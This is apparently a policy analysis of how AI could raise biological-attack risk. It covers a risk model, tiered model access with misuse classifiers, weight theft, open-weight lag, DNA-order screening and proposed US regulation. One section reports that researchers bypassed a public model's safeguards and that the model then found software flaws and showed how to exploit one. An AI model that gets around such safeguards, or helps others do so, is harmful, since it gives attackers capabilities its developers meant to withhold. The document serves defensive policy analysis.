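The likelihood of an attack cannot be estimated from improved laboratory performance alone, even if the improvement is large. Righetti estimates it by multiplying five quantities: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also manage the operations, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would cause an epidemic. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

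He then compares the present with a world where AI has passed his tests for both laboratory work and operations, and nobody has added new safeguards.

| Righetti's estimate | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| People able to make one and manage the operations | 89,000 | 981,000 |
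| Chance of a lone-wolf epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Most of the added risk comes from people with some scientific education but no specialist training. Righetti estimates that the world has about 20 million science graduates with enough money to try, compared with about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates. Raising the share who could succeed from 1% to 11% among the graduates would therefore add far more people than doubling it among the specialists.

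The expected deaths are an average over many years. Most years would have no such epidemic, but one that did happen might kill about 2.5 million people. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is only modest support, since they were reviewing Righetti's framework. He also drew on the survey that produced the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.3%, so the two studies are not independent.

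The least certain number in the model is the share of people who would try. Righetti puts it at about 3 in 100 million science graduates a year and assumes it would double if AI made success more likely. Experts disagree about the figure, and governments that might know more do not publish their information. If the true share were ten times smaller, the risk would be about ten times smaller, however capable the AI was.

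From past attacks and a survey of forecasters, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. He checked this against how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. By his estimate, of those who put in one month, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year, so AI would have to help people who would otherwise stop within a few months. The faster progress in the trial could therefore matter, even though it did not lead to more people finishing.

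The trial is a rough version of Righetti's laboratory test, and we can't tell from it whether the models of mid-2025 passed. The top of its confidence interval is an uplift of nearly 11 percentage points, just above his threshold of 10. Its tasks were also easier than the complete project he has in mind. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group, roughly twice as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise from 6.6%.

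## Whether restrictions on access can hold

Righetti's estimate of the added risk from AI assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards. But AI companies already limit what the public can do with their best models, and in November 2026 the US government issued a policy on where the scientists it funds may buy synthetic DNA. The third premise of the case for severe harm is that capable AI systems will reach people who mean harm despite such measures.

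Restrictions probably keep the most capable systems from most of these people, but only for a limited time. Open-weight models appear to be less than a year behind the best closed ones. The value of the restrictions therefore depends on what defenders do with the delay.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions with different safeguards. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, while security teams and life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

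When someone sends a request to Fable 5.2, classifiers check it for dangerous uses of cybersecurity or biology. If they flag the request, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic says this model is usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The company also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

This arrangement began only in June 2026. That spring, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for Mythos Preview and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it gave the public access to Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

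### The cost of blocking harmless work

Classifiers make mistakes partly because harmful and beneficial research can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request about the venom could not easily distinguish someone developing a medicine from someone making a poison.

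Anthropic has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Because misuse is rare, this can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, and one dangerous request would still get through.

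When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But they mainly affected a few professions. The company had blocked almost all biology questions, so biologists could hardly use the model for work. An update in August cut biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company now has a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards.

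Blocking can also hurt defenders, who need to look for flaws in their own software. A large security company can apply for verified access, but a small hospital with one IT worker may never find the time.

Verification also cannot identify everyone who means harm. Bruce Ivins, suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, could have cited his job in biodefence when asking for access. The five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September all involved working scientists.

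### What happened when a safeguard failed

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days later.

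Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The bypass therefore gave attackers little they could not already get, but it showed that the safeguards could fail. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. In the draft, severity depends on how far the bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The worst kind would be a "universal" bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to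 make any model completely resistant.

A bypass that works on only a narrow range of requests is less useful for a long project than for a single question. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many different problems over several months, and each request would give the developer another chance to notice the misuse. A universal bypass would remove much of that protection.

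### How far behind open-weight models are

None of these safeguards affects someone who runs a different model on a private computer. Researchers estimate how long a restriction on closed models can last by counting the months between when a closed model first reaches a given score and when an open-weight model matches it.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is consistent with later results for Kimi K3. In July 2026, Kimi K3 had not yet matched Claude Mythos Preview's April average on AISI's simulated company network, so it was still more than three months behind.

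Amodei gives a somewhat longer figure for AI in general. In the November essay, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is a weaker guide than AISI's tests because it is one executive's judgement and not all Chinese models are open-weight.

The lag in biology is harder to measure. A model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, was among the top scorers on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests little or no lag in written knowledge. The test is a much weaker measure of how well each model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

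If open-weight models lag by a year or less in biology, people can already download models about as capable as those that gave beginners no clear benefit in the 2025 laboratory trial. This is mildly reassuring about today's open-weight models, but it can't be used to predict how much those of 2028 will help beginners.

For software, even a short lag between closed and open-weight models can be useful indefinitely. If defenders search their programs for flaws with each new closed model, an open-weight model that catches up months later will mostly find ones they have already repaired. But users would still have to install the repairs.

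Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. Once an open-weight model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, nobody can withdraw it, and a better closed model does not make anyone immune to the virus. The delay before such a model is released helps only if governments use it to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines or controlling materials.

The lag also matters less over five years than over one. Even with a 12-month lag, any dangerous ability that closed models gain before December 2030 would be available in an open-weight model by December 2031, unless the companies that publish the best open-weight models stop publishing them or fall further behind.

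### Stolen models and resold accounts

A thief who copied a closed model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, could immediately run it without its classifiers. Anyone with the stolen copy would therefore face no lag.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Many of them may have been minor, and outsiders cannot tell from this number how many remain.

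Resale is easier than theft, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already seen attackers use illegally resold access. Someone who buys a stolen or falsely registered account for a public model still faces its classifiers. A verified account has looser safeguards, so it would be worth more to a criminal. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep verified users few, even though many honest defenders need access.

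### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA online, and anyone who wanted to build a virus from a digital design would need to obtain the genetic material somehow. A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. A match may be innocent, since a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus. Someone therefore has to investigate it before the supplier ships the order.

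Screening works the same way whether the design came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it remains useful after open-weight models catch up.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA-making machines must refuse any job that the software has not authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

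The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Even then it will not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves both covered and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole US market.

Three biosecurity experts interviewed by the journal *Science* cautiously welcomed the policy, according to a summary in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories, and wanted more spending on vaccines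 and hospitals.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

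Screening also needs upkeep. In October 2025, researchers reported a gap in suppliers' screening software, and its makers had released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened, and 90% of those caught a dangerous test order, such an order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. That would be a great improvement on the result of the MIT study that Amodei cites, in which nearly every company filled the order, but more than a quarter of such orders would still go unnoticed.

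### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Governments could also try to slow the development of dangerous abilities. Amodei's November essay proposes a US law for companies at or near the frontier of AI, with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hacking. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
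- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could hold back models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

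Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

The proposals go much further than US policy. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. AI Central's *Free to Build* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and the administration dropped it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require companies to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

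In August, David Sacks had attacked the idea of government testing before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that the wait for approval would let China win (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him at length). His objection is strongest against a test that even weak models must pass. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, and would try to preserve the American lead by restricting AI chip exports to China and China's remote use of foreign data centres.

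Other critics disagree about who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the AI industry should police itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The November plan partly addresses this by giving regulators the final decision. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to that too, because he says Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

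Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the standard is too low. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" as a model for the industry.

### Is the delay long enough?

The 60-to-90-day wait would help defenders indirectly, by delaying the next model. It would not directly give anyone time to install a software fix, because it limits how a company uses a new model in its own research but does not stop the company from selling it. If a much stronger model appeared every six months and each wait delayed the next one by its full length, the interval would grow to eight or nine months, and there would be about seven new generations in five years instead of ten. The real effect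 would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

Repeated waits could also use up the American lead. If the lead is 6 to 12 months and each wait shortens it by three months, two to four waits would eliminate it unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Open-weight models would not arrive sooner, but defenders would no longer have a better model to prepare with. This is a good reason to seek an agreement with China, which Amodei also proposes. Regulators could hold back a release without this drawback if defenders could use the model in the meantime.

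| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Proposed wait before a model helps build its successor | 60 to 90 days |
| Lag of open-weight models in hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| American lead over Chinese models, by Amodei's estimate | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Time between Microsoft's fix and the WannaCry worm, 2017 | 2 months |
| Time for the US policy on DNA orders to take full effect | About 11 months |
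| Time from the first Covid-19 genome to an authorised vaccine, 2020 | About 11 months |

For software, four to seven months is long enough for an organisation that installs fixes within weeks. It is too short for many others, such as those that still lacked Microsoft's fix when WannaCry struck. Longer delays would help, and so would money and staff for the hospitals and small agencies that fall behind on updates.

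For biology, none of these delays is long enough to build a defence from scratch. The Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but most of the world's population still waited months more for a dose. Laws are also slow. The White House issued its policy on DNA orders 15 months after its own deadline, and full enforcement will come 26 months after that deadline.

Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. If open-weight models trail it by 4 to 12 months in biology, one with similar abilities will appear between January and September 2027. The American policy on DNA orders does not take full effect until October 2027.
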